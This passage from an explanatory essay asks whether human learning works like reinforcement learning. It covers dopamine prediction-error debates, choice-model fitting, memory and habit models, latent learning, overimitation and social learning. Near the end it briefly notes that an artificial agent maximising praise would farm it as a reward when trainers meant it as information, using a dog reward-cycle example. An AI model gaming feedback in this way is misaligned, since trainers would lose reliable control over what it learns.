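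Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint from Namboodiri's laboratory, dispute this interpretation. They argue that when several cues lead to the same reward, animals start to group them. A reward after the second cue then supports the belief that cues of this sort precede reward, which partly protects the first cue's association with reward. As evidence, they note that Qian's animals learned about the second cue unusually quickly. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after the result was known, much like the adjustable learning rate that the same laboratory calls ad hoc in a TD model. Jeong and colleagues concede that neither kind of model accounts naturally for generalisation between cues.

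Their new experiments are more persuasive than the rejoinder. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then stopped rewarding A until the mice no longer licked for it. When rewards for A resumed, the mice relearned it within a few trials, so they must have kept the old memory. ANCCR explains this familiar result because, under the theory, an animal updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, and none had arrived.

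Another group of mice went through the same treatment of A while B continued to bring rewards. According to ANCCR, receiving rewards that A had not preceded should erase the memory of A. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during those rewards, the memory of A survived and the mice relearned A quickly.

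Some theories based on reward prediction errors can explain the first part of this. In these theories, animals divide their experience into hidden contexts and store the old memory under a context that no longer seems to apply. Whether the memory survives would then depend on which context the animal inferred while A was going unrewarded. Jeong and colleagues therefore separated the two stages. They gave mice five days of A without reward, which should have protected the memory, and only then gave them days of rewarded B. The mice still relearned A slowly. Rewards that came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A had apparently damaged their memory of it. A forward-looking account would probably need new assumptions to explain this.

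The evidence from missing rewards is less clear. Jeong and colleagues cite an experiment by Burwell and colleagues in which removing the dopamine dip at a missing reward made animals stop responding to a cue sooner. If the dip were a negative prediction error, removing it should have made them stop later. Yet earlier work found that stimulating dopamine neurons when a reward is missing keeps animals responding to the cue, as the classic account predicts. These results conflict, though the two manipulations may differ in strength, since one cancels a dip and the other adds a burst.

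Licking may also be a less reliable guide to learning than both camps assume. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, which works within the TD framework, finds that responses during contingency degradation follow the size of the dopamine signal rather than the value of the cue. If dopamine prompts immediate responses as well as driving learning, a drop in licking doesn't necessarily mean that a mouse has learned less.

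### What carries over to people

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that animals learn from a mismatch between what they predicted and what happened. Even the ANCCR model keeps running estimates and corrects them when a reward arrives without the expected cue before it, although in that model dopamine does not carry the correction. The dispute is over whether dopamine signals a single error about value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD framework substantially or to abandon it.

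The answer bears on the claim that people learn by the same kind of algorithm as artificial agents. If dopamine carries a single error signal about value, the brain contains something very like the core of a model-free agent. If it also carries errors about neutral events, the brain looks more like a model-based agent, and reward is responsible for less of what the animal knows. In ANCCR, rewards and other important events still trigger learning, but the animal stores a record of their likely causes rather than a table of values. All three could count as reinforcement learning in the broad sense, but they would support quite different conclusions about which artificial agents resemble us.

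Most of the detailed evidence comes from rodents. The monkey recordings and the few measurements in people make it likely that human dopamine neurons also respond when outcomes are better or worse than expected, but nobody has repeated the decisive tests in humans, including the experiments on blocking with stimulated dopamine neurons and on late dips. The nearest thing to human evidence for ANCCR is a preliminary finding by Jeong and colleagues that people who received cocaine in a treatment setting, away from their usual surroundings, reported using less of it over the following year. Such self-reports can't distinguish one learning rule from another.

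The experiments also cover very short periods. A mouse might wait a second or so after a tone for sugar water, whereas Sutton's example is building a company over ten years. Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was unclear how far into the future the brain could predict. Dopamine recordings have since taught us a lot about rewards that are seconds away, but almost nothing about those that are years away.

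## Do people's choices in learning experiments follow reinforcement learning?

Psychologists study human RL mostly through choices, because choice experiments are easy to run and probes can rarely be placed in a person's striatum. They have someone choose between a few options for points hundreds of times, then check whether a set of RL equations predicts similar choices. It usually does, but several recent studies suggest that the equations often fit for the wrong reasons, and that in short experiments people rely heavily on memory, habit and their understanding of the task.

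### How psychologists fit a learning model to choices

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The usual model keeps a value $Q$ for each machine. After each choice, it corrects the chosen machine's value by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error, just as in the calculation for Pavlov's dogs. It also needs a rule for turning values into choices, since people don't always pick the option they think is best. The standard rule is called softmax:

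$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(\text{left})}}{e^{\beta Q(\text{left})} + e^{\beta Q(\text{right})}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how strictly choices follow the values. If the left machine has a value of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, a $\beta$ of 5 gives a 73% chance of choosing left, while a $\beta$ of 1 gives only 55%.

To fit the model, the researcher computes the probability it gives to each choice the person made. A computer then searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximize the product of these probabilities. The researcher fits rival models the same way and selects whichever model predicts best, either after a penalty for extra parameters or when tested on people whose choices were not used in the fitting.

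This procedure can only find the best of the models that researchers included. It can't show that people compute prediction errors, because a different process may lead to nearly the same choices. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) describes two ways this can mislead researchers. Some people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome. A model with no term for that tendency can fit their choices by learning a lot from wins and little from losses, so the researcher may conclude that the person ignores bad news. Other people remember what happened last time. Someone who finds the right key for a picture and presses it correctly from then on will appear to have a very high learning rate, even if they never averaged rewards.

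The fitted parameters also change from task to task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three learning tasks to the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, and fitted the best RL model they could find to each task. The average learning rate after a positive outcome was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. A learner with a rate of 0.07 needs about ten outcomes to close half the gap between its estimate and the true value, while one with a rate of 0.77 closes about three-quarters of it after one outcome. People's learning rates in one task did not predict their rates in another, though estimates of how randomly they chose were somewhat predictive across tasks.

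These differences don't necessarily count against RL. The highest rate came from a task in which the rewarded box switched sides without warning, so a sensible learner should update quickly. The lowest came from a task whose model also included a memory process, which accounted for much of the fast learning. But if a person's learning rate depends this much on the situation, something else in the person has to set it, and the simple equations leave that out.

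### The two-step task

Fitting models is more informative when rival models make different predictions about a person's next choice. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which model-free and model-based learners should sometimes make opposite choices.

In each trial of this two-step task, the participant first chooses between two symbols. The left symbol, say, leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30%, and the right symbol does the reverse. Each screen then offers two more symbols, which pay money with different probabilities. These probabilities drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning until the end.

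The revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose both screens currently seem to be worth 0.5. The participant picks the left symbol, lands on green against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the green screen, say to 0.6, and works out what each symbol is now worth:

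- Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-based learner switches to the right symbol because that symbol is more likely to lead back to green. If the participant had won nothing on green, the model-free learner would have been more likely to switch and the model-based learner more likely to stay.

Seventeen people did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. On average, reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based learner. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. People differed a good deal, and only 7 of the 17 clearly showed both patterns individually.

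In the brain scans, the prediction-error signal in the striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values, in roughly the proportions that best explained each person's choices. Many researchers had assumed that this signal came from a separate model-free system, in which case it would not have depended on the task's structure. Daw and colleagues took the result as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

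Later work questioned whether the task separates the two strategies at all. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated versions of the task in which purely model-free strategies looked model-based. Model-based strategies can also look model-free, and this may be the more common mistake with human participants. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how two researchers set out to study habits but found results that neither strategy could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions, the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

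Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, report this result and explain it with simulations. A learner who plans well but misunderstands how the task works can appear to mix the two strategies. For example, suppose a participant thinks that a rare transition means the symbols have swapped destinations. If this participant chooses left, lands on green through a rare transition and wins, they will choose left again to return to green. A model-free learner would also choose left again, but this participant does so by planning.

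The story experiments were small, with 21 people in a version about magic carpets and 24 in a version about spaceships (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a poster on the project). Still, *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that model-based choice depends mainly on whether people know how the task is structured.

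Other studies have found much less planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports no evidence of model-based choice in a two-step task, either in patients with frontal brain damage or in healthy comparison participants. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task offers little incentive to plan, so motivation may partly explain this variation. The 61% and 39% are best read as describing how 17 people handled one set of instructions, not as an estimate of how much human learning in general is model-free.

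### Errors that people repeat

Collins looked for model-free learning in a simpler setting, where planning ahead doesn't help. Participants see one picture at a time, such as a cat or an elephant, and press one of three keys. Exactly one key is correct for each picture, and the screen shows whether the press was right. Each block uses new pictures, and the number to learn at once varies from two to six. Each picture comes up 10 to 15 times in its block, mixed in with the others.

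This number matters because of working memory, the small amount of information a person can actively keep in mind. With two pictures, people can remember the answers and make almost no errors after the first few tries, but with six they can't, and their accuracy improves gradually. Psychologists, including Collins in earlier work, had assumed that RL produces this gradual improvement.

If people's choices follow reinforcement learning, people should learn from their errors even when there are six pictures to remember. This is easy to check with three keys, because each picture has two possible errors. Suppose the middle key is correct for the cat, and a reward-driven learner has pressed left twice and right once. The learner has had more negative feedback about left, so if they make another error, they should be more likely to press right. With only two keys, this comparison is impossible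 because each picture has only one possible error.

Collins analysed seven datasets covering 594 people, including children from the age of 8 and patients with schizophrenia. She compared the two kinds of error in the six datasets where the feedback was always truthful. When people had few pictures to learn, they avoided repeating their errors, but this tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew. Five of these datasets went up to six pictures, and in four of those, people learning six pictures seemed to take no account of their past errors. In two datasets the tendency reversed late in the larger blocks, and when people went wrong, they mostly pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

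Participants kept getting better at pressing the correct keys, so they weren't just guessing. If they had pressed randomly often enough to hide the effect, they would have been far less accurate. In one dataset, 30 people earned points in half the blocks and tried to avoid losing points in the other half, and they behaved the same way in both. This counts against the objection that scoring 0 isn't unpleasant enough to learn from.

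Collins then compared models. All the main ones mixed two processes:

$$P(\text{key}) = \rho\,P_{\text{memory}}(\text{key}) + (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{slow}}(\text{key})$$

The memory process learns an answer in one trial but soon starts to forget it. Its share of control, $\rho$ (rho), falls once there are more pictures than it can hold. If a person can hold three pictures and the share is 0.9 for up to three, it drops to 0.45 for six. The slow process controls the rest.

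When the slow process was ordinary RL, no version of the model reproduced the errors. Collins tried versions in which RL forgets, RL learns nothing from negative feedback, or people have a favourite key, among others. Ignoring negative feedback wasn't enough because working memory still has some influence with six pictures, and it steers people away from past errors. To match the data, the slow process had to make people more likely to repeat those errors.

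In the best model, the slow process was a habit process instead. Its rule looks almost identical to the RL rule:

$$\text{RL:}\quad Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q) \qquad\qquad \text{Habit:}\quad H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H)$$

If a key has a strength of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and pressing the key turns out to be wrong ($r = 0$), the RL rule lowers the strength to 0.45, while the habit rule raises it to 0.55. The fitted model allows for people learning more slowly from wrong presses than from right ones, so the outcome can affect how much a press strengthens the habit, but a wrong press never weakens it.

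This combination beat working memory plus RL in all six datasets with truthful feedback. The seventh dataset was a fairer test of RL because its feedback was sometimes misleading. The correct key produced positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time, depending on the block, so averaging over several outcomes was useful. Memory plus habit did better there too, although this dataset had only 34 people.

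### How memory and habit learn together

Collins simulated a habit process that never learns from failure, giving it a choice between two slot machines. On its own, the process performed at chance no matter how much the machines' payouts differed. Combined with even a crude memory, it came to prefer the better machine.

For example, suppose the left machine pays 80% of the time and the right one 20%. The memory process recalls only the last outcome from each machine. It picks the machine that paid on its last play, or chooses at random if both or neither did. By itself, this rule chooses the left machine on 80% of trials in the long run, and it can't do better because it never remembers more than one outcome per machine.

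Now let memory and habit each control half the choices. At first the habit process has no preference, so the pair choose left about 65% of the time, halfway between 80% and 50%. Over 20 trials that comes to 13 choices of the left machine and 7 of the right. If both habits start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the habit strengths are now:

- Left: $1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 0.75$
- Right: $1 - 0.9^{7} \approx 0.52$

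With a $\beta$ of 5, the habit process would now pick the left machine about 75% of the time on its own. Habit and memory together therefore choose left more often than before, which strengthens the left habit further. The habit process never registered a win. Its preference for left came from repeating choices that memory had based on wins, and it lasted after memory no longer held those wins.

The habit rule never reduces either strength, so after very many trials both would approach 1 and the preference would fade. This hadn't yet become a problem in Collins's simulations, where the results were similar after 20 and 50 trials. The habit process also developed a stronger preference when the gap between the machines was larger, as an RL learner would. In an ordinary two-option experiment, a researcher could easily mistake one process for the other.

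Neither process is RL in Collins's sense, a slow, high-capacity system that stores values and corrects them using prediction errors. Working memory uses outcomes but holds few items and soon loses them, while the habit process can hold many items but doesn't estimate how good anything is. Together, the two do meet the broader definition of RL, because they learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow. Their design also resembles the one Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice, except that working memory, rather than a reward prediction error, selects the actions that become habits.

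A weakness of this arrangement is that people who practise while their memory is overloaded will also practise some errors, and the habit process will preserve them. People who have taught themselves to type or play the guitar may recognise this.

Collins doesn't rule out a small contribution from RL, because a model with memory, habit and RL could also reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted worse than a model with only memory and habit. She adds that other experiments might show this contribution more clearly.

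### What a single running value leaves out

Another way to test RL models is to estimate how well any model could predict people's choices, then measure how far RL falls short of that. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues did this with an online experiment in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026). On each trial, people chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points. Each option's points drifted independently over the 150 trials of a block. After exclusions, the dataset contained more than 600,000 choices from 862 people.

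They fitted each model to 80% of the people and tested it on 86 others. Guessing would predict 25% of choices.

| Model | What it can use to update an option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard RL model | The latest reward and the option's old value, in a fixed equation, plus a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| RL-shaped neural network | The same information, in any equation | 60.8% |
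| Network with context | Also the current values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Network with memory | A flexible memory of past rewards and another of past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the person's history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

The 60.8% figure is the most useful one in the table. When an RL model fits badly, psychologists usually adjust its equation, for example by assuming that people overreact to very large rewards or learn less about options they already like. The RL-shaped network covers all such adjustments at once, because it can learn any rule that turns the latest reward and the old value into a new value. It did no better than the standard model, within the margin of error, and the rule it learned was nearly a straight line, much like the textbook one. So the textbook equation is about as good as an equation of its kind can be, and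 it falls short because one running value per option doesn't hold enough information about the past.

The result does not rule out RL models that keep track of more than this. The standard model still gets about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the best prediction anyone achieved, and it fails in specific, recognisable situations.

For instance, suppose that one option has just paid 60 points after paying 40, and another has just paid 60 after paying 80. A learner that keeps a running average, starting from 50 with a learning rate of 0.5, values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so it is more inclined to stay with the second, even though its payments are falling. People instead preferred to stay with an option whose payments had just gone up, as though they expected the rise to continue. They also stuck with one option for long stretches and then tried all four in turn, a pattern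 that the RL-shaped network produced much less often.

The network with memory reproduced these habits much better. Eckstein and colleagues found that it computed a fresh value for an option from the latest reward, instead of correcting the old value by a prediction error. Its memory of earlier rewards determined how high a value that reward produced, so the same number of points could make an option attractive in one situation and not in another. Parts of the memory still behaved something like running averages, rising a little after large rewards and falling a little after small ones. But they tracked the overall level of rewards, over shorter or longer periods, instead of the value of each option.

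Part of the memory network's advantage might come from detecting differences between people. A network that remembers someone's first fifty choices can infer what kind of player they are and predict their later choices better, but that improvement wouldn't be evidence about how people learn. Eckstein and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this doesn't explain their main results, though they accept that it may contribute to some of them.

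### Rewards that people give themselves

Eckstein and colleagues paid every participant the same hourly rate, with no bonus for doing well. The points in the task were worth nothing, but people still worked for them and scored well above chance. In the usual picture of RL, anything outside the inborn reward function becomes attractive only by leading to things like food and safety. Points on a screen are hard to fit into this picture without a long explanation involving school marks and approval.

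Molinaro and Collins (2026) extended the idea in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. They used the picture-and-key task with six pictures, but in some blocks they replaced the points with abstract images that participants had never seen. Before each trial, the screen showed two images, one labeled "goal" and the other "nongoal". A correct key press produced the goal image. People learned the right keys from these images, although nobody had paired the images with anything pleasant.

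Participants learned less well from goal images than from points, even when a whole block had just one goal image. Their performance got steadily worse as the number of goals in a block rose from one to four. Remembering what currently counts as success seems to use some of the limited memory that people need for learning the keys.

A second experiment showed how people get around this limit. Every block had four goal images and four others, made up of simple coloured shapes. In some blocks, a single feature separated the two groups, such as when all the goal images were filled in and all the others were empty. In other blocks, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough, even though they saw each goal image equally often in both conditions. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a simple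 rule, which they can eventually apply without effort, leaving working memory free for other things.

People may have used the goal image only as a sign that they had pressed the right key, not as a reward. The behaviour alone can't exclude this, though Molinaro and Collins cite earlier work in which such outcomes engaged the brain's reward circuits. The experimenters also chose the goals, and the participants only adopted them. Still, people evidently can take on a new goal and learn from whether they have reached it. If that counts as RL, then people partly construct their own reward function and can replace it within minutes. This makes them more capable than a learner with a fixed reward function, but it also makes it harder to say what they are maximising.

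### What defenders of RL models can reply

All of these experiments are short. A participant in Collins's task sees each picture at most 15 times, usually within a few minutes, and conscious memory is most useful in those conditions. Slow value learning might add little in that time but much more over years. Collins reports some evidence for this. In experiments that test people again later, without feedback and when working memory can't help, their choices fit standard accounts of RL.

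There is also direct evidence that reward affects people in ways they don't intend. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalysed a version of the two-step task in which the instructions made it clear that an option's position on the screen didn't affect its payoff. People were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward than after no reward. It's hard to see how planning could cause this, and a habit process that ignores outcomes doesn't explain it either, since the effect depended on whether people had won. A simple reward-driven process seems to have influenced people's choices against their better judgement. In this case the process learned something false, and the study does not show that it is responsible for much of what people learn.

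The most general reply is that RL theory has never required a learner to store only one number per option. A learner can base its values on a state that includes any summary of the past. On this view, the rich memory that Eckstein and colleagues found is part of the learner's state. In Sutton's description of an agent, the perception component produces this summary, and many artificial agents use a recurrent network for it.

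This is a good defence of RL as a field, but it makes the claim that people learn by RL much less informative. Once the state can contain any memory, almost any pattern of choices is compatible with RL, so the claim tells us little about how people learn. The defence also makes the learning rule less important. A learner with the right summary of its past may do well with many different rules, so the difficult part is forming the summary. Years of reward-driven learning may have taught people what to keep in memory, which would make RL central again, but none of these experiments tested this.

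### The same problem, but the same algorithm?

People in these experiments behave like RL agents at the computational level, which concerns only what problem the learner solves. They face unknown payoffs, get information only by acting, and make better choices over time. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, people scored above chance in 4,085 of 4,134 blocks.

At the algorithmic level, the resemblance is much weaker than the popularity of RL models suggests. The specific claim that people mainly store a value for each option and correct it by prediction errors does badly in every task researchers have designed to test it against memory and habit. The broader claim that people combine reward with memory and a model of the task does well, but it would also be true of many very different learners. Brain data don't establish the specific claim either, because a striatal signal that looks like a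 prediction error could be based on expectations from memory or planning, and Daw and colleagues' scans suggest that to some extent it is.

Human success in learning tasks is therefore weak evidence for the power of simple value updating in artificial agents. An agent that only updated values would lack most of what made the participants quick. It would also lack their initial understanding of the task, which isn't a learning algorithm. In the magic carpet and spaceship experiments, giving people a better explanation before they received any rewards was enough to change how they chose.

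## How much do people learn without reward?

Besides learning from explanations, people learn without reward by observing and copying others. AI researchers disagree about how much that matters. In 2025 Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about it at length, starting with whether children learn by imitation.

Patel assumed that children learn by imitation. He said that small children try to copy the sounds their mother makes, and that they imitate more complex things as they grow. Sutton replied that in the first six months, infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone showing them which movements to make. An infant may want to produce a sound it has heard, but it has no example of the muscle actions required. Sutton added that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He regarded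 school as an exception that shouldn't guide a theory of learning, since squirrels learn about the world without it.

Patel replied by citing Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Someone who lives by hunting seals in the Arctic has to make bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No individual could reason all of this out. The culture found methods that work over many generations, and each new hunter has to copy the elders before trying small improvements. Sutton agreed, but said that people were animals before they had language or culture. By then the two mostly disagreed about what needs explaining. Patel wanted to explain semiconductors and moon landings, which no other animal has managed, while Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence.

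In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton called learning from others "extremely important", but he still held that no animal learns from correct answers in the way supervised learning requires. A pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, he said, but nobody tells the pupil how to move their muscles to say it. Javed, his former student and co-founder, added that he would make a different sound if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does.

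Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about much else but accepts this point. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he writes that animals may watch demonstrations, but no other animal moves their limbs for them. The closest case he can think of is a parent holding a child's hand to show how a spoon works.

But the Paris example contains two kinds of learning. A person may well find the muscle movements for saying "Paris" by trial and error, but has to learn from other people that Paris is the answer and how the word should sound. So Sutton's claim that people don't do supervised learning in the strict sense is compatible with Patel's claim that they get most of their advanced knowledge from others.

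### Learning before any reward arrives

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen junctions, each with a way forward and a dead end. Each rat made one run a day. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and kept entering dead ends, improving only slightly. The remaining rats found no food for ten days, then found some on the eleventh. The next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food on every run.

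A simple model-free learner couldn't do this. Suppose all its values start at 0 and it updates each junction's value only from what comes immediately next. The first meal raises the value of only the last junction, because the earlier junctions led to places whose values were still 0. The next run carries some value back to the thirteenth junction, the one after that to the twelfth, and so on, so the first junction gains value only on the fourteenth rewarded run. A learner that keeps a fading record of recently visited junctions can update them all at the first meal, but it will also give some credit to the dead ends it entered on the way.

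A model-based learner needs to know only the maze's layout and where the food is. The rats had apparently learned the layout during ten days of wandering. Tolman called this latent learning because it didn't show until the rats had a reason to use it.

Behaviourists pointed out that the rats that never found food still improved a little, and suggested that something else might have rewarded them, such as leaving the maze at the end of the run. Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, eventually separated the strength of a habit from the incentive to act on it. In his theory, a weak reward could build the right habits without much visible effect, and food would then give the rats a reason to use them. This explains the maze result reasonably well, but it explains sensory preconditioning less well, because those rats linked a tone to a light before either signalled food.

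Human infants can also learn from experience that brings no obvious reward. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthesised speech, made from four invented words such as "bidaku" and "padoti". There were no pauses and no changes of stress, so only the statistics of the syllables showed where words began and ended. The useful statistic is a transitional probability:

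$$P(\text{next syllable} \mid \text{this syllable}) = \frac{\text{times the pair occurs}}{\text{times this syllable occurs}}$$

Each word occurred 45 times. "Da" followed "bi" every time, so the probability of "da" after "bi" was 1. Any of the three other words could follow "bidaku", so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times, a probability of about 0.33. A learner that notices these drops in probability can find the boundaries between words.

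The researchers then tested 24 infants on words from the stream and on "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. The infants listened to the part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to the words for 6.77 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is less familiar, so the difference suggests that they had picked out the words. But the difference was small, and the words had also occurred more often than the part-words. Two years later, the same researchers made some words twice as common to compare words and part-words that had occurred equally often, and infants still told them apart.

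Both experiments count against the claim that reward is responsible for most of what people know, but they don't refute Sutton, who gives reward only a small part in building a model of the world. The infant result also weakens one contrast he draws between people and language models. When Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton objected that this isn't a real goal because a system doesn't influence the words it predicts. The infants didn't influence the syllables either, and they still learned something that would help them with a language.

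### Copying steps that do nothing

Henrich's account of culture implies that people should sometimes copy actions whose purpose they can't see. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested this on young chimpanzees and on children aged three and four. An adult showed each of them how to get a treat out of a box with a stick. The adult began with useless steps, such as poking the stick into a hole at the top, and then got the treat by reaching in through a door at the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see that the stick in the top hole hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless steps, but the children kept copying them.

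A learner that maximises reward should behave more like the chimpanzees, because the useless steps take effort and delay a treat it could get without them. In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil made the children's behaviour harder to explain. They first taught children to point out the silly part of a demonstration, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for correct answers. The children then watched an adult open a puzzle box with some needless steps, and they copied those steps even when the experimenters had warned them not to do anything silly. Children who saw no demonstration generally opened the boxes efficiently, so the task wasn't confusing them.

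Lyons and his colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. Ben Kenward later found that preschoolers protested when a puppet left out the needless step, which suggests that children also copy such steps because they see them as rules. These experiments can't rule out that reinforcement taught the children to copy, since they may have earned approval for copying adults thousands of times before they entered the laboratory.

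Henrich describes a case in which this habit, which looks foolish with a puzzle box, saves lives. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan families scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. If a cook skips most of this and just boils the root, the bitter taste goes away and nobody falls ill that week, but the poisoning builds up over years. Immediate rewards therefore favour skipping the steps that matter, since this saves hours of work and the meal seems fine. A family that copies the whole procedure does better than one that experiments and judges the results by how people feel soon after eating.

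People can also learn how good an option is by watching what happens to someone else. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* gives the example of Adélie penguins, which wait on the ice until one has gone into the water and follow if no predator appears. Trial and error would be a bad way for an individual penguin to learn whether the water is safe, since an error could be fatal.

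But learning by watching isn't quite the same as learning by doing. In *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, Nicolle, Symmonds and Dolan (2011) compared people who chose for themselves with people who observed the outcomes of others' choices. Observers overvalued the worst options but not the better ones. Nicolle and colleagues suggest that people underestimate the chance of bad events until those events happen to them. Direct experience therefore taught people something that observation didn't, which partly supports Sutton.

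### Praise as a message

Praise and punishment are the part of childhood that looks most like reinforcement learning. For example, a parent gives a two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet, and the child does it again. The child may have learned that using the toilet earns sweets, which is a lesson about reward. But the child may instead have taken the sweet as evidence of what the parent wants, and learned that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

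In a task with one action, these two lessons lead to the same behaviour. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) separates them by using tasks with several steps. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk up a path into the house. The dog starts on tile A, moves to tile B, and then enters the house, where the task ends. The owner gives it a biscuit worth 1 for each step in the right direction.

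Going straight home earns two biscuits. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But the dog could also walk from A to B, collect a biscuit, go back to A and start again. If stepping back costs nothing, the dog gets a biscuit on every second step for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3. A dog that maximises reward will never go indoors. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Scolding the dog for going back helps only if the scolding is severe enough:

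| Feedback for stepping back from B to A | Value of going straight home | Value of walking back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| −0.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The owner could also fix the problem by rewarding only the last step.

A learner that treats biscuits as signals doesn't have this problem. It asks which behaviour the owner most likely has in mind, given the feedback so far. In the model by Ho and colleagues, it uses Bayes' rule:

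$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{target}) \times \prod_i P(\text{feedback}_i \mid \text{situation}_i, \text{action}_i, \text{target})$$

Suppose the dog on tile B starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to want it to go in or to go back. It also assumes that owners reward a correct step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After one biscuit for going in, it's 90% sure that going in is correct, and after two it's about 99% sure. It uses the biscuits only to learn what the owner wants, so it has no reason to go back for more.

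Ho and colleagues then had people train virtual dogs in three sets of experiments. Some participants judged individual actions, some taught a dog programmed to improve over time, and others taught learning algorithms that treated feedback either as reward or as a signal. A person who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid feedback that lets the dog gain net reward by going round in circles, or at least change it once the dog starts doing so. Across the experiments, people instead showed a strong bias towards giving feedback that worked as a signal, including patterns that would lead a reward-maximising learner astray.

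These experiments measure what teachers expect of learners, not how children respond to praise. People may also be poor at designing incentives. But their expectations presumably come from dealing with other people, and if children maximised praise as a standard RL agent would, ordinary parents would constantly be teaching them to do half of a task over and over. Some children do try this with sticker charts, so the signalling account can't fully explain their behaviour either. The mismatch could matter a good deal for artificial agents, because an agent that maximises praise will treat it as a reward to collect even when its trainer meant it as information.

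In 2021, Natalia Vélez and Hyowon Gweon criticized RL models of social learning more generally, arguing that they usually treat what other people do as a simple cue that predicts reward, and so leave out the learner's understanding of why people do it. Suppose a colleague walks past an empty café and joins the queue at a crowded one. In a cue-based model, her choice raises the value an observer assigns to the crowded café. But an observer who knows she is meeting a friend there will learn almost nothing about the coffee, while one who knows she has tried both cafés may be convinced by this single choice that the crowded one is better.

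Vélez and Gweon say that a model of social learning needs a model of minds that explains how people's hidden beliefs and desires lead to their visible actions. They called their critique optimistic because they think researchers could combine such a model with RL. If they're right, people may still learn from reward which café they enjoyed, but reward can't explain how they learn so much from watching a stranger once.

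### What a newborn already has

Learners also inherit some abilities, which they don't have to acquire by trial and error. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL agent would. He thinks much of what people call learning is maturation, the growth of a brain according to an inherited plan, and most of the rest is refinement of existing abilities. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he said that humans use RL mainly for motor tasks, such as throwing something through a hoop, and hardly at all for problem-solving.

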